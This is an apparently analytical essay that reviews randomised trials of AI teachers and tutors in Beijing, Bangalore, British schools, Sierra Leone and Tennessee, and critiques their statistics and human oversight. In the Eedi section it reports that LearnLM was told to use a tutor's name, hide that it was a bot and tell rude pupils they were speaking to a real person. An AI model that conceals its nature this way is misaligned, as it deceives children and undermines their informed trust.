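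The reported test of whether the groups differ cannot settle which account of the video is correct. It gives *F* = 7.673, where *F* is the variation between the groups divided by the variation within them. Both accounts produce the same variation between groups, about 0.200, because the AI and human groups each had 41 students in the analysis, so swapping their places does not change it. The variation within groups is then 0.200 ÷ 7.673 ≈ 0.026 either way, and its square root, about 0.16, is the standard deviation of the scores. The AI's lead over the human lecturer is therefore about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for an educational experiment.

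Other passages in the paper fit the table better. In the conclusion, Qin and colleagues write that the AI group had better learning outcomes than the human group, "with similar advantages over the MOOC group in terms of perceived control". This limits the advantage over the video group to how students felt. The abstract also says that the AI group had higher perceived control than both other groups, but doesn't mention higher test scores than the video group. Most likely, someone misread a row of the table while writing the results, though the mistake could be in the table.

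No later version has resolved this question. In May 2026, Hao's *Publications* page included no journal version of the trial, and her website lists it as a preprint, a paper released before journal publication. Anyone with the data could quickly answer it by printing the three group averages.

Earlier research makes the table's version of the results believable. *Video Improves Learning in Higher Education* (Noetel, Griffith and colleagues, 2021) pooled 105 randomised trials with 7,776 students. Replacing existing teaching with video raised learning by 0.28 standard deviations, and adding video to existing teaching raised it by 0.80. Noetel's university, ACU, reports that 83 of the studies replaced lectures or tutorials with video, and that most of these found better results with video. Noetel and colleagues caution that publication bias and flaws in the experiments may have affected the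 figures. In the Beijing trial's table, the video group scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the lecture group. That is much more than the pooled estimate of 0.28, so either the video was unusually good, the live lecture was unusually poor, or chance widened the gap.

If the table is correct, the trial did not find a benefit from the agent, but it did not rule out a modest one either. With groups of this size, a measured lead of 0.3 questions is compatible with a true difference of between about one question in the video's favour and 1.4 in the agent's.

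### Does control help students learn?

Qin and colleagues argue that perceived control partly explains why the AI group did better. Students who felt more in control tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.23), and the link remained after adjusting for gender, age, prior knowledge and how well students said they managed their own studying. Each extra point on the control scale was associated with a score 0.055 higher.

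That link is too weak to explain the result. Even if it were entirely causal, the AI group's extra 0.732 points of control would account for only 0.732 × 0.055 ≈ 0.040 points of its lead over the human group, which is less than a third. The video group felt only about 0.316 points more in control than the human group, which would account for 0.017 points of the 0.112-point lead shown in the table.

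The link may not be causal. The equation doesn't account for which group a student was in, so anything else that made the AI lecture effective would look like a benefit of feeling in control. Students may also feel in control because they find the lecture easy to follow.

Older studies suggest that learner control has little effect by itself. *Updated Meta-Analysis of Learner Control Within Educational Technology* (Karich, Burns and Maki, 2014) combined 29 results from 18 studies and found an average effect of 0.05 standard deviations, which is close to zero, though it found moderate effects in history and social studies and in comprehensive technology programmes. Education Week (2014) notes that the 18 studies appeared between 1996 and 2012, and that a 1996 review had reached much the same conclusion.

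Those studies came long before LLMs, and the software in them could not answer an unexpected question. "Control" can also mean choosing the topics, skipping sections, asking for more practice or setting the speed, and experiments often change several of these at once. An average near zero could therefore hide one kind of control that helps and another that hurts, such as letting a beginner skip the exercises she most needs.

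Control over pace is the kind of control that matters most here, and *Learning from interactive video* tested it directly. In the experiment, 128 participants watched a video about clouds and lightning. Some could control its pace and others could not, but the researchers held total learning time equal. Controlling the pace had no effect. This would make sense if self-pacing usually works by giving people more time with the material. In Beijing, however, the students who set their own pace spent less time and still did better.

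The video group may have benefited from something other than self-pacing. Unlike a live lecture, a recording has no latecomers or digressions, and a student who briefly loses track can go back. Sitting still for thirty fewer minutes may also leave students fresher for the test. A fourth group that watched the same recording at a fixed speed would have separated the effect of pacing from these other effects.

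### Skin conductance and brain activity

In April 2026 the team presented a follow-up, *Can AI Instructional Agents Better Foster Student Engagement?* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which measured engagement physically instead of with questionnaires. The team recorded students' skin conductance, which rises with sweating and so with emotional arousal, and their brain's electrical activity, using electroencephalography (EEG).

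Students with human teachers generally showed stronger skin responses. Their arousal rose when they talked with the teacher instead of listening. Talking with the AI made skin conductance more variable and increased the share of high-frequency brain activity, which Liu and colleagues interpret as greater cognitive and emotional engagement. They conclude that human and AI teachers have complementary roles.

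This conclusion is more cautious than the trial's and probably wise, but the measurements support it only loosely. Sweat indicates arousal, which can come from interest or from the fear of looking stupid in front of a professor. High-frequency brain activity is also ambiguous, because a student might be thinking hard about the subject or about how to phrase her question. Neither signal shows whether she learned anything. The findings do suggest that students react differently to a person than to an AI, which the trial's engagement questionnaires had not picked up.

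Peng, Nastase and colleagues, who are outside the Tsinghua team, found something similar in a brain-imaging experiment with 57 participants, described in *Scaffolding human and AI instruction*. Some students first chatted briefly with an instructor they knew to be either a human or an AI. Everyone then watched the same 14-minute video lecture inside a scanner, according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). The two groups that had chatted did not differ significantly in recall, comprehension or the ability to apply what they had learned, and both did better than students who had no chat. However, students felt less close to the AI instructor.

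The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate difference between the human and the AI. But it offers some support for interaction, because students who had a conversation beforehand learned more from the same video than those who had not. A short conversation followed by a recording that a human has made and checked might therefore be a cheaper alternative to an AI lecturer.

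### From two modules to a whole course

The Beijing trial covered two modules of a general-education course and tested students straight after the teaching. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the advantage lasts, or whether it would appear in harder courses or those built around problems and discussion. A lecture is also a fairly low standard for comparison. A Harvard trial, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), used a tougher one, comparing an AI tutor with a class in which students worked actively on the material.

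Another problem is that the team removed 15 of the 140 students after assigning them to groups, because those 15 had given the same rating to more than 90 per cent of the questionnaire items. That is a sensible reason to distrust their questionnaires, but not their test answers. A student's boredom with a questionnaire may also depend on the lesson she has just had, so removing these students could have upset the balance that randomisation created. It would have been better to compare the test scores of all 140.

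The trial's five authors also co-wrote the paper on MAIC by Yu and colleagues, and Hao leads educational research within the MAIC team. People who build a system know best how to set it up for a test, but they also have reasons to want it to do well. A trial run by another university, with several human lecturers, would address this conflict of interest and the possibility that the one lecturer taught worse than usual.

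A whole course would also test parts of a lecturer's job that two modules can't, such as keeping students going until the end and noticing who has stopped coming. The trial measured neither of these. All 140 participants completed the experiment, whereas most of the students in the eight-week run of Tsinghua's AI course dropped out.

Given this result, an institution could reasonably try replacing some live lectures, especially large ones where few students ask questions. It would still need the lecturer to prepare the slides and scripts, as in the trial, where all three groups depended on the lecturer's work. It would also need someone to write and mark the assessments.

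The institution should also consider using the video before it considers the agent. An instructor can correct a recording once and know what every student will hear, which she can't do with the agent's replies. If each student asks seven more questions of the agent than of the chatbot, a course of 200 students produces about 1,400 extra replies over two modules, and reading them at 30 seconds each would take nearly 12 hours. Qin and colleagues report how often students asked questions but not how often the answers were right. The extra checking might be worth it if students get nearly two more answers right out of 16, as the paper's text reports, but the gain in its table is about a quarter of a question.

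## A graduate course at the Indian Institute of Science with an AI as main instructor

In August 2025 the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bangalore began a cloud computing course (on renting computing power and storage over the internet) with an AI agent as the main instructor for the whole semester, whereas the Beijing trial covered two modules. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (Simmhan and Kulkarni, 2025) describes the course's early weeks. Yogesh Simmhan is the professor who taught the course and Varad Kulkarni was one of his teaching assistants, so once again the people who built the system are evaluating it. The 17 enrolled students were senior undergraduates, master's students and doctoral students.

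Cloud computing was a convenient choice of subject. So much about it is online that an LLM's training data probably includes most of it, and the agent needed little extra material. A course on a professor's unpublished research would be a harder test.

The agent ran in Microsoft Teams Copilot, at first on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its instructions had three parts. One set its role and directed it to keep to the subject and put facts ahead of agreeing with the student. Another called for practical examples and prompts that make students reflect. The last, which changed weekly, listed the sub-topics and what students should be able to do with each.

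This course is a borderline case of an AI teacher agent because students mostly chose what to ask about and when to move on, though the agent could start a short quiz or a recap. In Tsinghua's courses, the agent leads the lesson.

### A 90-minute class

Simmhan opened each class by introducing the topics and explaining what he expected students to learn. The students then questioned the agent on their own laptops, at their own pace. They could refer to his slides, partly for the diagrams and partly as a hint about how far to go. They could also ask the agent for a quiz to see how they were doing.

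When they finished, each student uploaded the chat transcript through an online form. They then split into groups of four to discuss the material and write multiple-choice questions about it. Simmhan spent the last part of the class answering questions, and occasionally set a surprise quiz.

Simmhan and Kulkarni write that an earlier "flipped classroom", in which students study the material beforehand and use the class for discussion, had not worked because students resisted preparing. Students therefore used the agent in class, and once they had started there, they were more willing to carry on outside it.

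The group discussion may also have worked as a check on the AI, although Simmhan and Kulkarni present it only as a way to reinforce understanding. Each student had just had a different conversation with the agent, so if it had told one of them something false, the other three might well have contradicted it. A student could also raise the error during Simmhan's question time, but only if they already had doubts.

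The eight teaching functions ended up with these people and systems:

| Function | Who did most of it | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the curriculum | Professor | He developed it in conversation with Copilot and Gemini |
| Making the material | AI agent, which wrote its explanations during the chat | The professor supplied slides and figures |
| Pacing | Student | The professor set the topics for each week |
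| Answering questions | AI agent | Classmates helped in groups, the professor at the end of class |
| Motivating | Professor, by scheduling the work in class and requiring attendance | The agent offered quizzes and encouragement to reflect |
| Watching over welfare | Nobody in particular | The professor and assistants saw the students every week |
| Assessing | Professor | A second AI scored the transcripts |
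| Certifying | Professor and IISc | |

The teaching assistants also led a weekly lab, where students practised with cloud technologies. Of the work in the table, the AI took over most of the explaining and students took over the pacing. IISc's *Introduction to Cloud Computing* (2025), the official course page, names Simmhan as the instructor and lists the Copilot agent among the teaching assistants, even though it also states that AI agents "will serve as your teaching instructor". Simmhan was therefore clearly the person students should complain to if the course went badly.

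IISc planned to give 40 of the 100 marks for quizzes and a final exam, which students would take in class under supervision, without books, notes or AI.

### A second AI to score the conversations

Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, read every transcript and scored it on three measures. Coverage is the share of the listed sub-topics that a student discussed. Depth is 0 for a brief mention, 1 for a basic question, 2 for follow-ups or comparisons, and 3 for a close examination. Turn length is the number of words in a student's message. The system emailed each student a report after class and gave Simmhan the results for the class as a whole.

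Simmhan and Kulkarni see a privacy advantage in no human having to read a student's chats, but this also means that no human routinely reads what the agent taught. All three scores measure the student's side of the conversation, so a report could be excellent even if the agent had confidently taught a false rule. A student's message about being overwhelmed might not reach any human either. With a class this small, Simmhan could have asked permission to read two anonymised transcripts after each session, which would have taken him little time.

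Simmhan and Kulkarni do not report checking the model's scores against a human reader's. That matters more if the scores affect grades. According to the IISc page, the course set aside about 15 marks for transcripts and weekly surveys, and the evaluation would consider how much information students had drawn out of the agent. The page did not specify whether a person or the AI would award the marks. Either way, students who expect marks for engagement have a reason to write longer messages and ask more follow-up questions, even if they are not curious about the answers.

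### Fewer sub-topics, discussed in more depth

Simmhan and Kulkarni compare two topics from early in the course. They had planned one week, or two classes, for each topic, but each took three classes.

| | Virtualization and containers | Cloud services and deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-topics on the list | 20 | 21 |
| Median coverage | 52.5% | 31.0% |
| Coverage in sub-topics | 10 or 11 | 6 or 7 |
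| Sub-topics not discussed | 9 or 10 | 14 or 15 |
| Median depth (0 to 3) | 1.33 | 2.06 |
| Median turn length | 48.2 words | 54.4 words |

Simmhan and Kulkarni interpret this as a move from broad exploration to deeper, more focused inquiry. The same figures could mean that students did not cover most of the syllabus. On the second topic, the typical student discussed about a third of the listed material.

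A rough calculation favours the less flattering reading. The depth score must be an average over only the sub-topics a student discussed, because 6.5 sub-topics at the maximum depth of 3 would average at most 0.93 over all 21. Multiplying coverage by depth therefore gives a crude total for the whole conversation, which is 10.5 × 1.33 ≈ 14.0 for the first topic and 6.5 × 2.06 ≈ 13.4 for the second. The total hardly changed, as one would expect if students had a fixed amount of time and spent it on fewer sub-topics. This is weak evidence, because the calculation multiplies medians and treats ratings as quantities.

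Time was short. If the agent had half of each class, which is a guess, three classes would give a student 135 minutes for 21 sub-topics, or less than six and a half minutes each. Simmhan and Kulkarni acknowledge that students often spent longer on the first sub-topics and had too little time for the later ones. This uneven pacing would lower coverage and raise depth without anyone having decided to inquire more deeply.

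The less flattering reading may be too harsh. Simmhan and Kulkarni define coverage by session and do not say whether they combined each student's transcripts from the three classes. If they did not, a student who discussed six or seven new sub-topics in each class would have covered nearly the whole list. Students could also learn from the slides, and some may have skipped sub-topics they already knew. Two topics are also too few to establish a trend, because the second may lend itself to longer discussion.

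The transcripts record the order in which students took up the sub-topics, which could help show why they missed some. Students probably ran out of time if the missed sub-topics cluster at the end of the list, and probably chose which to skip if the gaps are scattered. Simmhan could also label each quiz question with its sub-topic and compare each student's answers on the sub-topics they had and hadn't discussed. A short test beforehand would help distinguish students who skipped a sub-topic because they already knew it from those who never reached it.

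Higher engagement scores can't replace such a comparison. Simmhan and Kulkarni write that "engagement alone does not guarantee learning effectiveness". Learning can also improve without a visible rise in engagement, as *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found. A university that judged the AI in that trial by engagement alone would have missed the benefit. The estimated effect on engagement was −0.07 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.35 to 0.20), so a modest change in either direction is possible. The trial's engagement measures, such as attendance and homework completion, were also different from those at IISc.

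### Who makes sure that students cover the syllabus

Some of the agent's faults were easy to see, such as occasional references with web addresses that did not exist. It also offered to draw diagrams, then took a long time to produce ones that were incomplete, wrong or superficial. Simmhan supplied his own instead, so he still had to do a laborious part of the lecture preparation himself. Newer models may do better with both references and diagrams.

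Students' uncertainty about the syllabus is a harder problem, because a more accurate model would not remove it. Students did not know how deeply to study each sub-topic, and they worried about what the exams would cover because they had not all heard the same lecture.

When 17 students set their own pace, they can each end up with different gaps, without anyone having decided that those gaps are acceptable. A lecturer who runs out of time knows what she has skipped, and all her students have missed the same material, so she can add a class or drop the exam question.

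The class report was meant to help Simmhan step in, either in his introduction or during question time. The report works well for this when nearly everyone has skipped the same sub-topic. But if each student discussed 31 per cent of the list and their choices were spread evenly, about five students would have discussed each sub-topic and twelve would have missed it. No sub-topic would stand out as the one to explain, and Simmhan could not teach all 21 in the last few minutes of a class.

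Each student also received her own report and could go back to the agent after class. A graduate student can be expected to study what is on the list, but it is less fair to expect her to know how much understanding is enough, because she is new to the subject and someone else is writing the exam. The professor should make that judgement, even if he has left the explaining to the agent and let students set the pace.

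Simmhan accepted part of this responsibility. He gave students detailed lists of sub-topics with the level of understanding expected, and Simmhan and Kulkarni report that the surprise quizzes "somewhat eased" the worry about exams. He could also have had the agent require at least one basic question about every examinable sub-topic before a student went deeper into any of them. The agent already had the list, and one of its ready-made prompts let students ask about their progress, but using it was optional. A required minimum would take away some of the freedom that the format is supposed to offer, but students who don't know what they are missing would probably benefit overall.

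The supervised quizzes provided a later check. Students took one at the end of each module, every two to four weeks, and IISc planned for Simmhan to follow each quiz with a revision lecture based on the results. By then a student could have built three weeks of work on a misunderstanding, but the lecture would still come before the final exam. The quizzes also tested what students knew rather than how much they typed.

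### A second year, but no study of grades

IISc repeated the course in August 2026 and now calls the AI agents the "primary teaching instructor". IISc's *Introduction to Cloud Computing* (2026) sets out several changes that bear on coverage:

| | 2025 plan | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks of topics | 12 | 11 |
| Marks for supervised quizzes and exam | 40 | 54 |
| Quizzes per module | One | One adapted to the student's progress, one standardised |
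| Study with the agent outside class | Part of the transcript mark | Up to 4 extra marks |
| Group work | A regular part of the course, worth 20 marks | Occasional |

IISc does not give reasons for these changes, but most would help with the first year's problems. The standardised quiz matters most, because a quiz adapted to each student's progress may never test what that student skipped. Extra marks for study outside class reward students who finish the list. Making group work occasional would make the problems worse if students were catching the agent's mistakes in those discussions.

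It is still unknown whether students learned the subject well. In October 2025 Simmhan and Kulkarni promised a more rigorous study after the course ended, which would compare students' engagement to their graded work. They also said that a more detailed examination was awaiting ethics approval. That December they and a colleague spoke at EduHiPC (2025), a workshop on computing education in Hyderabad, about early insights from AI tutors in a graduate course. As of July 2026, Simmhan's publication list at IISc included no study of grades.

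A study of one class will leave a lot of doubt even once it is published. With 17 students, a correlation between engagement and marks would have to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Tsinghua's team found correlations of only about 0.35 between messages and scores. Adding the 2026 class would help, but IISc would still need a lecture-taught group for comparison.

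## Trials in which human teachers or tutors stayed in charge

IISc had no comparison group, but other researchers have run randomised trials in which a teacher or tutor stayed in charge while an AI did part of the teaching. Their oversight varied widely, from tutors who read every AI message before a pupil saw it to teachers who supervised a room where pupils could choose whether to use an AI tutor.

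### Tutors who approved every message

Eedi is an online mathematics platform that hundreds of British secondary schools use in lessons. A pupil who gets a question wrong can receive a pre-written hint or chat by text with a human tutor. In May and June 2025, Eedi and Google tested whether LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model trained further for teaching, could write the tutor's side of the chat. They report the trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025).

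The 165 pupils were 13 to 15 years old and came from five schools. The researchers randomly assigned 91 of them to hints and 74 to tutoring. Each time a pupil in the tutoring group made a mistake on the first question of a unit, the platform chose at random between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM with a human supervising. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, did both jobs. When supervising, they could approve, edit or replace LearnLM's drafts, and they had to keep revising until they would be happy to send the message as their own.

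Pupils could not tell which kind of session they were in. They had agreed to take part knowing that tutors might use AI support, but LearnLM's instructions were to use a tutor's name and hide that it was a bot. The instructions included a stock reply to rude pupils, "please remember you are speaking to a real person!" This was half true because a real person approved each message, but it would be a lie if a school kept the instructions and removed the tutor.

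| After the help, the pupil... | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got at least one question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The evidence for LearnLM in the last row is weaker than the "clear advantage" the researchers see. Their 95 per cent interval for its 5.5-point lead runs from 1.4 points behind the human tutors to 12.4 points ahead, and they put the chance that LearnLM helped at all at 93.6 per cent. The measure is a single multiple-choice question, answered on the same day. However, tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning from LearnLM, and if they used these in their own sessions, the trial may understate the benefit.

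The trial can't show that LearnLM is reliable without tutors, because no group of pupils received its drafts directly and tutors changed a quarter of what it wrote. *Research Notes*, a summary from Stanford University, nevertheless says the results suggest that "AI can function as a reliable instructional tool on its ...".

*StudentBench* (2026) comes closer to testing AI tutoring without human approval. It randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring. The AI tutors planned the lessons and taught live, and students learned roughly as much from them as from the human tutors. But graduate school applicants probably need less help with patience and motivation than 13-year-olds in a compulsory maths lesson.

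### Good drafts or trusting reviewers

Tutors approved 74.4 per cent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. The share rises to 76.4 per cent when it includes drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to delete an emoji.

Pacing was the tutors' most common reason for changing a draft, at 44.3 per cent of edits. Another 33.6 per cent made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5 per cent adjusted its tone. LearnLM had instructions to teach by asking questions, and it often kept asking after the pupil had found the answer. One tutor described the typical reaction as "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" On roughly one draft in nine, an experienced teacher disagreed with the AI about when to move on. In Tsinghua's courses, nobody was there to overrule the manager agent in this way.

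The researchers report no harmful content and five factual errors, or 0.1 per cent of all drafts. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3, and another switched into Chinese characters. But they looked for errors only among the drafts that tutors had edited, so they would have missed any false statement that a tutor approved without editing it.

How much this matters depends on what share of the errors the tutors caught. The shares below are invented:

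| Share of errors caught | Errors in all drafts | Errors that reached pupils |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 10% | 50 | 45 |

Even in the bottom row, fewer than 1.5 per cent of the drafts contain an error, so LearnLM was usually accurate unless the tutors were very careless. Accuracy was easy here because Eedi supplied the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception.

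Automation bias could still have raised the approval rate. *Research Notes* points out that LearnLM offered tutors a single suggested reply, which makes approval the easiest choice. Fourteen of the 17 tutors said its most useful feature was helping them support several students at once, so they were often dividing their attention. Their edits show that they were looking at the messages, but mistakes in algebra are harder to spot than surface flaws such as a stray emoji. They may also have accepted questions that were correct but worse than their own would have been.

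I can only guess how carefully the tutors checked the drafts, since careful tutors with excellent drafts and hurried tutors with mediocre ones could both approve three quarters of them. To tell these cases apart, researchers could have other tutors, with plenty of time, grade a random mixture of approved and rejected drafts without knowing which was which. They could also vary how many chats a tutor handles. If tutors approve more drafts when they are busier, and the drafts are no better, they are checking less carefully.

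Planting false drafts would be the most direct test. Eedi and Google had a good opportunity to do this after the trial, when six tutors handled chats with six colleagues pretending to be pupils, because no child would have been misled.

The researchers used that exercise to measure workload instead. With LearnLM, a tutor could manage 3.5 chats at once, up from 2.3, but each chat took longer, so sessions per hour rose only from about 35 to 41. The estimated cost per session fell from £1.00 to 86p, of which LearnLM accounted for less than half a penny and the tutor's pay for the rest. Using LearnLM with prior approval therefore saves a school little money, whereas dropping the approval would remove nearly the whole cost of a session.

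Having a teacher between the AI and the class does not guarantee good teaching either. FutureEd describes a randomised trial in which giving teachers an AI teaching assistant left their students feeling less motivated to learn. Students of teachers who had been weaker beforehand also did worse in final exams. Alp Sungu, the lead author, suggested that teachers "might be using AI as a crutch". However, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites a trial in which live AI suggestions to human tutors raised students' mastery of topics by four percentage points, and students of the least experienced tutors gained most. Perhaps people are less likely to stop thinking when a child is waiting for an answer than when they are preparing a worksheet alone.

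### Teachers who built lessons around Gemini

In Sierra Leone, the AI's messages went directly to pupils, but teachers chose the lesson topic. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and the education organisation Fab AI, reports on a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 government-supported schools. The researchers randomly chose half of the classes in each school and grade to use Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that leads students through a problem with questions. The other classes had their usual maths lessons. All the teachers had received the same one-day training, and many taught both kinds of class.

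Before each Gemini lesson, the teachers set the objectives, wrote the prompts that pupils would type first and prepared questions for the blackboard. In the lesson, they introduced the topic, put pupils in pairs at a shared device and walked round helping those who were stuck. Afterwards they led a class discussion and summed up. Each school also had a field monitor to charge the devices and fix technical problems, and an ordinary school might not have someone in that role.

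Teachers supervised the sessions live, but none could have followed all the conversations. The average Gemini class had about 36 pupils, working in pairs on about 18 devices. Pupils and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages, or roughly five a minute in each class. Teachers could still notice when a pair was in difficulty or on the wrong topic. One recalled telling pupils to "type back the topic we are on" after Gemini had moved from arithmetic to angles. Two teachers described being overwhelmed by questions, with children calling for help from every side of the room.

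The researchers had asked for 12 hours of use over eight weeks, and classes averaged about 15. Pupils in the Gemini classes finished 0.258 standard deviations ahead, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 0.027 to 0.488. An outside organisation wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini, which reduces the concern about Google's interest in the result.

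Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, announced the results for Google DeepMind. The average conceals large differences between pupils. Let *z* be a pupil's score before the trial, in standard deviations above or below the average. The estimated gain is then

0.250 + 0.195 × *z*

Pupils who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, compared with about 0.06 for those who started one standard deviation below. Grade 8 pupils gained about 0.35, while grade 7 pupils did slightly worse with Gemini than without it (−0.08). The grade 7 result comes from only 16 classes and may not hold elsewhere, but a school with younger pupils has reason to be cautious about expecting a gain of 0.26.

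Eleven teachers said that poor reading and writing held pupils back. Yet pupils' initial reading scores did not predict who gained, perhaps because teachers often paired a stronger pupil with a weaker one. The LearnLM team and Fab AI acknowledge that the lessons combined teachers' planning, work in pairs and the AI. The trial measured their combined effect, so it can't show how much a class would gain from using Gemini without the teacher's preparation.

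### A tutor that pupils could ignore

Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years. The pupils were below grade level in maths and already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of roughly four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a website with exercises and videos. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, gave hints and questions but not answers.

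A teacher or remedial specialist led each session and could follow pupils' progress on a dashboard and change the level of the exercises. The trial compared Khanmigo with normal remedial teaching, which pupils in the other grades continued to receive. An adult taught them in small groups, and 14 of the 18 schools also used some other maths software.

Pupils practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week but made little use of its AI tutor, Khanmigo. In the second year, 96 per cent sent it at least one message, but the median pupil wrote to it in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About 39 per cent of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and 24 per cent were clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5 per cent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

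In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, and use did not detectably change, so having to click to open it was not the main obstacle. Requiring pupils to use a tutor might work better, but the evidence is still thin. In a one-class experiment in the same district, Oreopoulos, Low and their colleagues varied both access to an AI tutor and whether pupils had to use it after a mistake. The AI improved accuracy on the next question, but its effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

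Over the two years, pupils in the Khan Academy grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations a year more than the others. The difference was about 0.08 in the second year, when they practised more. Oreopoulos and Low found no clear differences in benefit between groups of pupils. They note that Khan Academy without an AI tutor produces similar gains per hour of practice, so the exercises may account for the whole effect.

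In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan prefers a larger figure from the same paper, 0.14. Khan founded Khan Academy, but the organisation did not design or run the trial. The 0.14 figure estimates the effect on pupils who stayed in the remedial sessions for the whole second year, whereas the lower figures include those who improved enough to leave. It is a fair number for a parent whose child will attend all year, but it depends on the assumption that pupils who left kept no benefit. Like the lower figures, it measures the effect of the whole programme rather than the tutor.

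### Instructors who designed their own AI tools

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* cites earlier studies in which students with generic chatbots or centrally designed tools did worse, possibly because they let the AI do work they needed to do themselves. Oreopoulos and Low describe one such experiment, in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in exams taken without it. A version that only gave guidance avoided this harm.

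In the 19-university trial, by contrast, scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59) on supervised exams taken without AI. Li, Bray and colleagues recruited 55 classes with 7,200 students and randomly chose which classes would start using AI at once and which would wait a term. Instructors designed their own tools with technical help from the researchers. Nineteen classes used coaching agents that asked questions, and eight had students interview simulated business contacts and other characters.

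Li and colleagues attribute the trial's success to the instructors' freedom to design for their own students. This explanation is plausible, since a lecturer knows where last year's class struggled, but the trial did not test it because none of the classes had a standard tool imposed on it. The instructors also had technical support that a lecturer with a new chatbot licence may not have.

Of the 25 instructors interviewed, six said the AI had changed how some students interacted with them, and one said that fewer students came to office hours. If those visits were only about deadlines, the time saved is a benefit. But office hours are one of the few times a lecturer sees a student alone, and a university that measures only exam scores would not notice if students in trouble had stopped coming. Four instructors read chat logs to find out what confused their students. This recovers some of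 what they would have learned in office hours about their teaching, but probably less about students' welfare.

### Why the results differ

| | British schools | Sierra Leone | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults' main job | Approve or rewrite each message | Plan the lesson, help pairs, lead discussion | Run the practice session |
| What started a conversation with the AI | A pupil's mistake | The teacher's lesson plan | Usually the pupil's own choice |
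| Comparison | Human tutor or hints | Ordinary lessons | Remedial groups, often with software |
| Result | 5.5 points above human tutors on the next topic, uncertain | +0.26 standard deviations | +0.06 to 0.08 a year |

The second row may explain a good deal. On Eedi, the tutor contacted the pupil after a mistake, and in Sierra Leone the lesson consisted of talking to Gemini. In Tennessee, pupils had to recognise that they were stuck and decide to ask for help, which struggling pupils often don't do. A teacher's most valuable contribution to an AI lesson might be to make sure that pupils talk to the AI.

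Other differences could produce the same pattern. An AI tutor will look better when compared with ordinary lessons in a country short of qualified teachers than when compared with an American remedial group of six students. The tests also differed. Half of the questions in Sierra Leone covered topics taught during the trial, while Tennessee used a broad national assessment, on which the effect of eight weeks of fractions lessons would show up less.

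The pupils' starting points also matter. All the pupils in the Tennessee programme started it behind in maths, and in Sierra Leone the weaker pupils gained least. The estimated gain for a Sierra Leone pupil one standard deviation below average was 0.06, close to the yearly gain in Tennessee. The match is partly luck, because the trials used different tests and populations, but it shows that the gap between their headline figures need not come from what the teachers did.

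To state the problem exactly, let *Y*(*a*, *h*) be the average score of a group of pupils when *a* is the AI they use (0 for none) and *h* is the job the adults do. The effect of changing the adults' job from *h*₁ to *h*₂ is

*Y*(*a*, *h*₂) − *Y*(*a*, *h*₁)

for the same kind of pupils and the same AI. The Sierra Leone and Tennessee trials each estimate something else, the difference between a package that includes AI and normal teaching. Subtracting 0.06 from 0.26 gives 0.20, but that figure mixes the teachers' roles with the country, the software, the test and the length of the trial.

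### A trial that varies the human role

A few researchers have kept the software the same and changed the human support. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied 83 government boarding schools in India that all had access to Khan Academy. They tested whether a stronger structure for using it in school would raise use and learning, and reported "massive learning gains". This is good evidence that adults can make practice software more effective, but the study did not test an AI teacher.

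*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials in which primary-school pupils used an AI literacy platform either independently or with an in-person tutor. According to Oreopoulos and Low, the tutors raised use but not achievement. LA School Report puts average use at about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, although the programme called for two 30-minute sessions. With so little use, the trials were very unlikely to find an effect on reading. They suggest that an adult's encouragement is not always enough to get children to use an AI tutor, but they don't show what a teacher adds once children are using one.

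A better trial would separate the adult who knows the subject from the adult who motivates. Every class would use the same AI teacher agent for the same hours, and every room would have an adult responsible for welfare. The researchers would then randomly assign classes to four groups:

| | Nobody reviews the teaching | A subject teacher follows the chats and can step in |
|---|---|---|
| Adult in the room only keeps order | A | B |
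| Adult in the room also coaches and motivates | C | D |

The researchers would measure the effect of the subject teacher by comparing groups B and D with A and C, and the effect of coaching by comparing C and D with A and B. A fifth group with ordinary lessons would show whether any of these arrangements works better than what schools already do. Pupils would take a supervised exam without AI at the end, and another some months later. Independent teachers would check a sample of the AI's messages for errors, including some that nobody had flagged. The researchers would also record which welfare concerns the adults noticed.

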